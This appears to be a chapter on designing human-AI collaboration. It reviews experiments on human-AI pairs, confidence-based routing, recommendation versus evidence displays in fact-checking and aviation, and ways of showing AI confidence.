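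Vaccaro and colleagues updated AutoAnalysis, their review of experiments with generative AI, on 26 October 2026. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. The main results are similar (95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets):

| | 2024 review | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
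| Person with AI, compared with the better party alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The −0.35 figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, and those came from 54 experiments. The results show that newer AI has not produced synergy by itself, but the intervals in the bottom row overlap a good deal, so we can't conclude that pairs have got worse.

In the 2024 review, the result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people were better alone, the pair beat both parties (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same interface for two tasks, and the AI was right 73 per cent of the time in both. People classifying birds scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they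 would have done better to leave the task to the AI.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. It also matters that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. If she is more accurate than the AI, her own answers already match the baseline, and she can fall below it only by switching to wrong advice. If she is less accurate, she has to accept the AI's answer in most disagreements just to match its accuracy.

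The update doesn't clearly replicate the gain for people who outperform the AI. Pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger, so designers can't assume that advice will help someone who already outperforms the AI.

Dividing the labour looks more promising, but there is little evidence. Only 3 experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance, with an average g of 0.22 (interval −0.42 to 0.87). In the update, experiments with some division of labour showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and did better relative to whichever was stronger alone, the person or the AI (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments, one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 is weak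 evidence. Experiments that divide the work may also use tasks that are easy to divide.

The main averages have limits too. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished and that the average gain of 0.53 is too high. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to how any one product will perform.

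### Routing by confidence

Routing means sending each case to the AI or to a person by a rule. The simplest rule uses a threshold on the AI's confidence, and a designer can set it up as follows:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's answer and confidence, a person's unaided answer, and the correct answer.
2. Set some of the cases aside for testing.
3. On the rest, convert the AI's stated confidence into the frequency with which it is right at that level.
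4. Try every threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each one, use the AI's answer when its confidence reaches the threshold and the person's answer when it doesn't. Keep the threshold that gives the most right answers.
5. Score the rule on the cases set aside, and compare it with the person alone and the AI alone.

Other rules also use the person's confidence. One takes the answer of the person or the AI, whichever is more confident. Another takes the person's answer only if her confidence is above one threshold and the AI's is below another. Comparing their confidence saves no labour, because a person has to answer every case. With a threshold on the AI's confidence, people don't have to see the cases on which the AI is confident.

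For any rule, the gain over the AI alone is

P(sent to the person, and only she is right) − P(sent to the person, and only the AI is right)

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the AI alone scored 80 per cent. When it had low confidence and the person disagreed with it, the person was right in 70 cases and the AI in 50. A router that sends all low-confidence cases to the person therefore gains 70 right answers, loses 50 and scores 82 per cent. The ideal user got the same score, but with routing nobody has to learn when to follow the AI.

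Routing cases by the AI's confidence works only if that confidence tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means confidence is useless for telling them apart. Good calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the AI is right, is not enough. An AI that is right 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

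People also have to err on different cases from the AI, because sending them the AI's doubtful cases gains nothing if they find those cases just as hard. Advice from the AI is likewise less useful when it draws on information the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines the AI's information with her own but ignores how much the two overlap. When the overlap is large, the pair never does better than both the person alone and the AI alone, however able the AI is, and the AI alone is the best choice as soon as it is better than she is.

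*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules with online workers and GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on tasks ranging from science questions to spotting deception. The best rule scored 69.3 per cent on the test items, compared with 68.9 per cent for the AI alone and 49.9 per cent for the workers' majority answer. Its gain over the AI was about 4 items in 952. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence did not predict whether it was right.

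### A test with evenly matched people and AI

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested routing under more favourable conditions, because their people and AI were about equally accurate. They used 3,957 items from eight datasets, with tasks that included checking facts, judging whether an AI's message was deceptive and deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements. Each item received three judgements without help and three with each of two kinds of AI assistance.

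The most common answer of three unaided raters was right on 62.5 per cent of items. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3 per cent. People were right and the AI wrong on 12.7 per cent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, would have scored 78.0 per cent. Pairing Sonnet with another AI would have helped less. On the test items, a perfect router between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would have scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 78 to 79 per cent for either model paired with people.

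No real router could be expected to reach 78.0 per cent, because that figure includes lucky guesses. Sonnet was wrong on about 35 per cent of items. If every question had been yes/no, someone tossing a coin would have been right on half of those, or 17 per cent of all items, which is more than the 12.7 per cent the raters managed. Many questions had more than two possible answers, so guesses would have been right less often, but the 12.7 per cent still overstates how often people knew the answer when the AI didn't.

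Some of the difference was clearly systematic. In one set of simple household tasks, people correctly refused 48 dangerous instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. People were more cautious in general and also refused 15 harmless instructions that Sonnet accepted. In a task about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly labeled as deceptive 31 honest reports that people had cleared, while people made the opposite mistake twice.

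The routers captured little of this. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and pairing of people with AI. For each combination they counted only the rule that scored best on the test items, which makes routing look better than it is. Even so, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better party alone. This comparison is demanding because it assumes the designer already knows which party is better on each dataset. Across all 3,163 test items, a rule that used whichever party's answers were more consistent scored 67.9 per cent, against 67.0 for Sonnet, a small gain given the ceiling of 79.1.

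Confidence carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. But the AI was often confidently wrong on the safety tasks. On dangerous household instructions, the consistency rule missed 39 chances for people to correct Sonnet because the model had given the same wrong answer all five times. Routers that read the internal activity of a smaller open model did no better overall.

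Shi and colleagues also had a language model route questions by their content, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' earlier study. This routing scored 4.6 points higher than the AI alone on deceptive messages but 6.9 points lower on questions about culture, and on average it did no better. Patterns found on one task evidently need to be tested again before they are used on another.

### What happened when raters saw the AI's work

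Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, the AI divided the question into subtasks, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 with candidate answers and 64.5 with subtasks. But where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with candidate answers and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with subtasks. Where the AI was right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 with subtasks.

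In one item, an assistant told a user that people of the user's demographic were less likely to have eating disorders, which implied that the user was male. It then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters agreed with the answer key that the second message was deceptive. Other raters saw a list of candidate answers, which included the correct one and one with a rationale calling the message truthful. Two out of three of these raters called the message honest.

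These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unaided judgements in separate studies and have no record of assigning raters at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Only 11 people supplied the unaided judgements on household tasks. On two datasets, the AI used for comparison had web search but the AI that assisted raters did not. The direction of the result is still credible, because Berger and colleagues' pooled data also show that AI advice makes people less accurate when it is wrong.

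A router sends a case to a person because the AI is probably wrong and the case needs independent judgement. If the drop is real, showing the person the AI's answer may remove that independence.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Judged against the assessments of five senior specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their assessments on average. The predictions improved the assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own judgement although both were based on the same X-ray.

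The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' assessments, so they had something to contribute. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to give most cases to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They also found that it would be best to give many more cases to radiologists with AI assistance if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information.

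### A procedure for dividing the cases

A designer can start with past cases that both the AI and unaided people have answered. She sorts them into groups by something known before the decision, such as the type of case or the AI's confidence. In each group, she counts the cases that only the person got right and those that only the AI got right. If some mistakes do more harm than others, she weights the counts to reflect that. She then tests the AI's advice on a sample from each group, comparing how well people do when they see its output with how well people and the AI each do alone.

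| Choice | Sign that favours it |
|---|---|
| Automate | The AI leads in every group, and people with its advice do no better than the AI alone |
| Leave to the person | The person leads in every group, and seeing the AI's output doesn't make her more accurate |
| Route | The AI leads in some groups and the person in others, and a rule based on those groups beats both parties on new cases |
| Advise | The person with the AI beats both parties alone, for example because she has information about the case that the AI lacks |

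The choice can differ between groups. A clinic might automate one kind of scan and have doctors read another with advice.

Sometimes the law requires a person to decide, or a rare error would do so much harm that someone has to look at every case. The AI may then be limited to advising, even where it would do better alone. The fair test is augmentation, meaning whether the person decides better with the AI than without it, together with accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. The designer should still record how much worse the pair performs than the AI alone, to show what is lost by keeping the person in charge.

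Small leads in the counts are unreliable. In the example of 1,000 cases, the person led the AI by 70 to 50 in the 120 low-confidence disagreements. If the two were equally good in those cases, chance would often produce a lead of about 11, so a lead of 20 suggests, but doesn't establish, that the person is better. With four times as many cases and the same proportions, the lead would be 80, which is much stronger evidence because chance would typically produce a lead of only about 22.

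The designer also has to repeat the count whenever the AI changes. Routing beat full automation in a fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) estimates that the advantage would almost disappear with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026.

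## Choosing between evidence and a recommendation

When a person and an AI work on the same case, the designer has to decide whether the AI will show the user the state of the world, an analysis of it, or a recommendation. For the four-month-old boy in Nairobi, the state of the world included a high heart rate. An analysis might have listed a heart defect among the possible causes. The recommendation was to check his heart.

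Raw information leaves the whole judgement to the user. A mistake in the AI's reasoning can't mislead her, and she can combine the information with things the AI doesn't know. But she may lack the time or knowledge to interpret it. A newly trained clinician who doesn't know how fast an infant's heart should beat learns little from a heart rate reading, but can act at once on advice to listen to the infant's chest. A recommendation also suits tasks in which the AI is far more accurate than its users. In the earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, people could add little by studying the evidence themselves.

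An AI's recommendation about whether to examine someone for a heart defect depends on the chance of a defect and on how much missing one matters compared with a needless examination. A user who disagrees with the recommendation can't easily tell whether she and the AI differ about the chance of a defect or about how high that chance must be to justify the examination. If the screen gives the chance as 5 per cent, she can decide for herself whether that is high enough.

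Recommendations may also change the order in which people think. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes forward reasoning, which runs from the facts through the options to a decision, from backward reasoning, which starts with the proposed answer and looks for anything wrong with it. Someone who reasons backward will probably check what is on the screen but is less likely to think of something missing from it.

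### Status and command displays in the cockpit

Aviation researchers distinguish status displays, which report a condition, from command displays, which give the pilot an instruction. *Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) was an early comparison of the two. People identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task, using an aid that gave them status information, a recommendation or both. All three forms helped when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, performance fell least among people who had seen only status information.

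Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two displays for pilots flying in icy conditions. Ice on the wings or the tail can cause a stall, but the recoveries are nearly opposite. The pilot lowers the nose after a wing stall and raises it after a tail stall, so a pilot who confuses the two can make the stall worse.

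Each of 27 commercial pilots flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The information was right 70 per cent of the time. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without an aid when the information was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information harmed performance most when it came from the command display and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

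Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who worked with Sarter on the wider icing project, report that pilots stalled in 30 per cent of cases without an aid, 18 per cent with correct information and 89 per cent with wrong information, with the two displays combined. If those rates held for every approach, an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time would lead to stalls in about 39 per cent of them, so pilots would be safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to match the stall rate without one. This is a rough figure, since pilots might treat a more reliable aid differently.

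The status display in this experiment showed the system's conclusion about where the ice was, which is an analysis rather than raw evidence. This may explain why it too could mislead pilots. The pilots had some evidence of their own, because the simulator shook as an iced aircraft would, but they had to interpret the shaking under time pressure.

Bragg and colleagues suggest command displays for problems that need an immediate response, even at the risk of some wrong actions. They suggest status displays when a wrong action would be very serious or the pilot has more time. A stall in icy conditions, the situation they studied, is both urgent and dangerous to mishandle, so their advice supports both kinds of display. Sarter and Schroeder prefer status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

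Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied 30 airline pilots who used one of three versions of a tool for replanning routes. With the first, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use. With the second, they could also ask for a route that met conditions they had set. With the third, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. When the computer's proposal was poor, pilots who received it automatically were more likely to accept it than those who had to sketch a route themselves. Both groups had the same sketching tools, so seeing the proposal evidently made pilots less likely to explore alternatives.

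### Diverting a flight

Zhang and colleagues ran a more recent test with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport to divert to in three simulated emergencies. All had a table listing the runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for nearby airports. Eight pilots had only this table. A second group also saw yellow and red highlights on possible problems, such as a wet runway, both in normal flight and in the emergency. A third group saw up to three recommended airports once the emergency began, with highlights to explain them. The last group saw highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

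In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover, which is close and has good ground connections to Hamburg. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the system didn't take traffic into account. The researchers had told pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table.

| What the pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
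|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Table and highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations in the emergency | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights in normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group shown recommendations alone differed clearly from the group shown the table alone (p = 0.02, one-sided). With eight pilots in each group, the difference between the recommendation and highlight groups could easily be due to chance. But the pilots' comments while deciding make backward reasoning more plausible. The only two pilots in the third group who avoided Hanover had both set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

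Highlights influenced pilots too. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who saw the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many who saw it in red also thought it was harmless but found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it made him look more closely at Hanover. A display without a recommendation can still influence people's decisions through what it emphasizes.

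Recommendations did not save time compared with highlights. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds sooner than those with the table alone, and the three versions did not differ clearly. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots who had used the highlights beforehand and then received a recommendation decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who received only the recommendation. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.073). Many of the faster group had already picked an airport in case of an urgent problem, so the recommendation confirmed their choice, while the other group had to check it first.

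Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having so much information in one place, which even the plain table provided. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Before building a recommender, a designer could therefore test a well-organized table, which may provide much of the benefit with less risk of bias.

### What happens when a more automated aid fails

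In *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Onnasch and colleagues ranked aids by degree of automation. An aid ranks higher if it takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or if it does more of the work within a stage. The researchers then compared how people performed when the aid worked and when it failed.

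With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and their workload tended to fall. But they knew less about what was going on, and they performed worse when the aid failed. The National Academies committee calls this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to helping choose the action. That boundary separates status displays from command displays, so the meta-analysis supports the results from the icing study.

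Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the aid fails and how much harm each failure does, as with the aid in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator. The meta-analysis can't show whether it is worthwhile for a particular product, and its experiments predate conversational AI. The National Academies committee accepts that AI can usefully help people choose an action, provided they can easily see what the recommendation is based on.

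### Ten displays for fact-checkers

The aviation studies tested small groups of pilots with simple aids. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a language model with hundreds of online raters. The raters judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, were factually accurate. The test set had 1,918 sentences, and trained fact-checkers had supplied the correct labels.

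The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, that the researchers had trained for fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and then rated the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs. They took the most common rating as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave this rating as its confidence.

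Jain and colleagues first tested routing, in which people rate the sentences the AI is least confident about. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of all sentences, and individual raters without help were right 75.1 per cent of the time. The researchers sent people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower. On these, the raters' majority answer was right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Using the majority answer on these sentences added about 30 correct ratings and raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 per cent. The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to score it.

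They next asked what help to give people on the 280 sentences. Help could easily backfire there, since the AI was less accurate than the people it was helping. Ten separate groups of raters, with about 72 people in each on average, judged sentences with different parts of the AI's output on display:

- *Search results* were the AI's queries and the web pages they returned.
- *Evidence* was a short list of quotations that the AI had selected, which a program had checked against the search results.
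- *Reasoning* was the AI's account of how the evidence bore on each claim.
- *Judgement* was its verdict on the sentence, sometimes with verdicts on each claim.
- *Confidence* was the share of runs behind that verdict, such as "low (65%)".

In one sample display, the AI checks the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One quotation in the evidence gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 milligrams, and another gives the vitamin C in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams. A rater who sees only these quotations can compare the figures herself. The full display also shows her the AI's comparison and its judgment that the claim is accurate.

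The table gives raters' individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. "Higher" and "lower" mark clear differences from the group without help.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
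| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | 84% | lower | no clear change |
| Overall judgement | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Overall judgement and confidence | higher | lower | no clear change |
| More than evidence, but no judgement (two versions) | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Opposing outputs, one for each rating | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

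The figure of about 45 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences. Seeing the AI's reasoning and judgements raised raters' accuracy by about 15 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 where the AI was wrong. The display carried several warnings that it might mislead, but raters still made errors by following it.

Showing raters only the evidence improved their accuracy where the AI was right and didn't reduce it where the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may still be sound when the AI's verdict is wrong. A rater can then reach the right answer from material that the AI misread. The AI's choice of quotations also seems to matter, because search results without them did not clearly help.

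The advantage of evidence over the other displays is less certain than it appears in the table. Its improvement over no help had a p-value of 0.023, which is only moderate support when nine displays are compared with the same group. It clearly beat only two other displays, the opposing outputs and the judgement with confidence. It is much more certain that showing everything did harm when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001).

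These results also indicate when a recommendation would be the better display. Suppose raters' accuracy when the AI was right, and their accuracy when it was wrong, both stayed as they are in the table. The display with reasoning and judgements would then beat evidence alone for any group of sentences on which the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. Above about 76 per cent, though, the AI alone would do better than people with either display. So if the designer can choose whether the AI or a person decides each case, showing a person a recommendation is best only between about 74 and 76 per cent. If a person has to decide every case, it is best anywhere above about 74 per cent, though people will then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

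Evidence also takes time to use. Raters took longer with every form of help than without it, and those who saw only search results took the longest. Extra pay did not solve over-reliance. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they were at least 80 per cent accurate, but those who saw reasoning and judgements still did worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

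### When the raters had more practice

To measure the combined effect of routing and evidence, Jain and colleagues ran another wave with 264 people, all of whom saw search results and evidence. The majority answer was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. With the AI's answers on the rest included, overall accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for routing with unaided raters.

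The researchers had opened this wave to everyone who had taken part before, so some raters were more practised than those in the first wave. In a later wave, unaided individuals were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first. Routing scored 90.3 per cent overall with these unaided raters and 90.5 per cent with raters who saw evidence. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gain that seemed to come from evidence.

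By this stage, evidence no longer clearly helped on the 280 difficult sentences. The display with evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence reduced raters' accuracy to 70.0 per cent, compared with 74.1 per cent without help. A display that helps newcomers may need to change as they improve. The waves were not a controlled experiment on practice, since people chose whether to return and some had worked on other fact-checking tasks between waves. But the comparison within the later wave shows that a designer can't rely on a test with beginners to predict how well a display will work for experienced users.

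### Splitting advice by its source

A designer who wants to keep the recommendation can also show the separate assessments behind it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Participants saw photographs of each car, its specifications and the asking price. The AI, GPT-5.1, assessed the price three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Half the participants saw only the combined assessment, and the other half saw all three.

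The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the photograph and specification assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

| | Combined advice only | Advice split by source |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 41.9% | 35.8% |
| Overrode wrong advice when the assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
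| Overrode wrong advice when the assessments disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Splitting the advice into separate assessments made participants more willing to follow it, right or wrong, but only when the assessments agreed. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Participants seem to have treated two matching assessments as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its errors.

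Fact-checkers who saw evidence had new facts to weigh. People judging the cars could already see the photographs and specifications, so the split display gave them more of the AI's opinions about facts they already had. That may be why the display persuaded them without making errors easier to find.

The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would avoid false reassurance, but it may do little else, because seeing a conflict did not change what people did. In this experiment they had no reason to change their answers, since a conflict did not make an error any more likely. In a real product, conflicts might predict errors. A designer can check this on past cases and, if they do, tell users how often the advice is wrong when its sources disagree. The experiment didn't test such a message. It also used only 16 cars on which the AI was wrong, so the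 size of the effect could differ with other cars.

### Evidence for and against each option

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that recommendations fit poorly with how people make decisions and take control away from them. Under his alternative, "evaluative AI", the user considers several possible answers and the aid shows her the evidence for and against each. The aid may help her find plausible options, but it doesn't have to tell her which to choose.

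In the Nairobi clinic, Njeri might have entered a cold as her first hypothesis. The aid could have listed the fever and stuffy nose as evidence for it and the high heart rate as a finding that a cold might not fully explain. She could then have asked about a heart defect. The aid would have listed the heart rate as evidence for one, with a note that fever also raises it. This would have given her a reason to listen to the boy's chest without instructing her to. But it would have taken longer than reading a yellow box, and it would have depended on someone thinking of a heart defect.

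Le, Miller and colleagues turned the proposal into a working system in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). They used a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e,

weight of evidence = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The weight is positive if the evidence is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and negative if it is less likely. Suppose that 60 per cent of infants with a heart defect have a high heart rate at a visit, compared with 20 per cent of those without one. A high rate is three times as likely in infants with a defect, so it counts in favour of one. But the weight measures only how much the evidence should change the user's belief, so a defect may still be unlikely if defects are rare. A display of weights therefore works best for users who know how common each condition is.

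In experiments on judging house prices, people who used the weights made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong advice than people who received recommendations. The people who used the weights also rejected correct advice slightly more often. The results are encouraging for Miller's idea, but judging house prices is a simple task with a few known features, where a program can calculate the weights from data.

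Jain and colleagues tested the nearest equivalent of Miller's proposal for a language model, a display of two opposing outputs. Raters saw one output that argued the sentence was accurate and another that argued it was inaccurate. They did no better than unaided raters where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong, so they may have ignored both outputs. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and the display contained twice as much text as the next longest one. A fairer test would use a few short quotations on each side, since selected quotations had helped raters when they appeared without an argument.

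Such a test would also need to include evidence against each option, which helps the user rule options out. Shi and colleagues showed raters lists of candidate answers with a rationale for each, and raters did worse with these lists where the AI was wrong. An AI can write a fluent case for almost any answer, so a list of supporting arguments may show the user only that each answer is defensible.

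## Showing how sure the AI is

A user can weigh an AI's answer better if she knows how likely it is to be right. Most AI systems can estimate this with a number. An image classifier gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1. With a language model, a designer can look up the probability that the model assigned to its answer, or run the model many times and count how often it gives the same answer.

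A useful confidence figure needs both calibration, which means it matches how often the AI is right, and discrimination, which means it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The table compares three ways of displaying one AI's confidence in its answers to 100 cases. The AI gets 72 of the 80 easier cases right and 8 of the 20 harder ones. Display A shows the same figure on every case, so it is calibrated but doesn't discriminate.

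| Display | Easier cases | Harder cases | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.160 |
| B | 90% | 40% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.120 |
| C | 99% | 70% | 0.132 | 0.75 | 0.144 |

The *expected calibration error* sorts cases into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. For display C,

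0.8 × |0.99 − 0.90| + 0.2 × |0.70 − 0.40| = 0.132

The AUROC, which also measures how well a router can sort cases, measures only discrimination. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and either poor discrimination or poor calibration raises the score. For display A, it is (80 × 0.2² + 20 × 0.8²) / 100 = 0.16.

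Suppose the user alone would get 11 of the 20 harder cases right, or 55 per cent. Display B shows her 40 per cent for those cases, so she keeps her own answers there and follows the AI on the rest, getting 83 right in total. Display C shows her 70 per cent, so she follows the AI throughout and gets 80. Adjusting the figures shown can easily repair display C, but not display A. The designer can look up how often the AI was right on past cases that display C marked 70 per cent, and show 40 instead.

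### An early test of confidence scores

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Participants answered first and then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was right about similar people.

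When the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent, participants who were shown that confidence switched to the AI more often than those who weren't. Participants who weren't shown it switched about equally often at every confidence level. The same pattern appeared among participants who had to hand over the case without seeing the AI's prediction.

However, their final accuracy did not improve. People alone were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, even the lowest. Someone who saw a low figure might keep her own answer, but it was no better than the AI's. When confidence was high, people and the AI seldom disagreed, so switching to the AI's answer more often gained little.

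The researchers also had half the participants work with an AI that didn't use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and pointed out on the screen that they had this extra information. This made no difference to how much they relied on the AI. But leaving out marital status lowered the AI's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent on ordinary cases, so the extra knowledge was worth very little. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

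Later studies suggest that an AI's stated confidence is only one of the things that influence whether people accept its answers. Rechkemmer and Yin, as summarized in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), found that the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of an AI's answers more than its stated confidence did. In the question-answering tasks of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of people's own initial confidence cut their odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 per cent. Someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch about 37 per cent of the time.

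Accurate confidence figures don't always produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people did better when the AI's confidence was overstated, perhaps because they otherwise gave good advice too little weight. Overstating confidence would do harm wherever the user knows more than the AI.

### Percentages, counts and labels

A percentage lets the user compare the AI's record with her own and weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would cause. But she may not know what the percentage refers to. "90 per cent" beside a diagnosis could mean that the patient has a 90 per cent chance of having the disease or that the AI is right about 90 per cent of all patients. She may also keep trusting the figure after it has stopped being accurate.

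In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) tested this second problem with 600 people, who each labelled 16 images. Some saw the AI's most likely label or its ten most likely labels, with a percentage beside each. Others saw a list of possible labels that was longer when the AI was less certain. Four of the images were ordinary photographs, on which the AI's percentages were well calibrated, and people who saw percentages did at least as well as those who saw the variable-length lists. The other twelve had heavy blur, frost or similar distortions that were not in the AI's training data. On these images the percentages were unreliable but people still relied on them, and those who saw the variable-length lists did better.

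A count can make clear which cases the figure covers. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy told participants that the AI's prediction was correct, for example, "9 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". They used counts because earlier work had found that people understand frequencies better than probabilities. Participants acted on the counts, but no group saw percentages, so the experiment can't show which format is better. Rounding to tenths can also mislead, because 96 per cent confidence becomes "10 times out of 10". Counts out of 100 largely avoid this problem.

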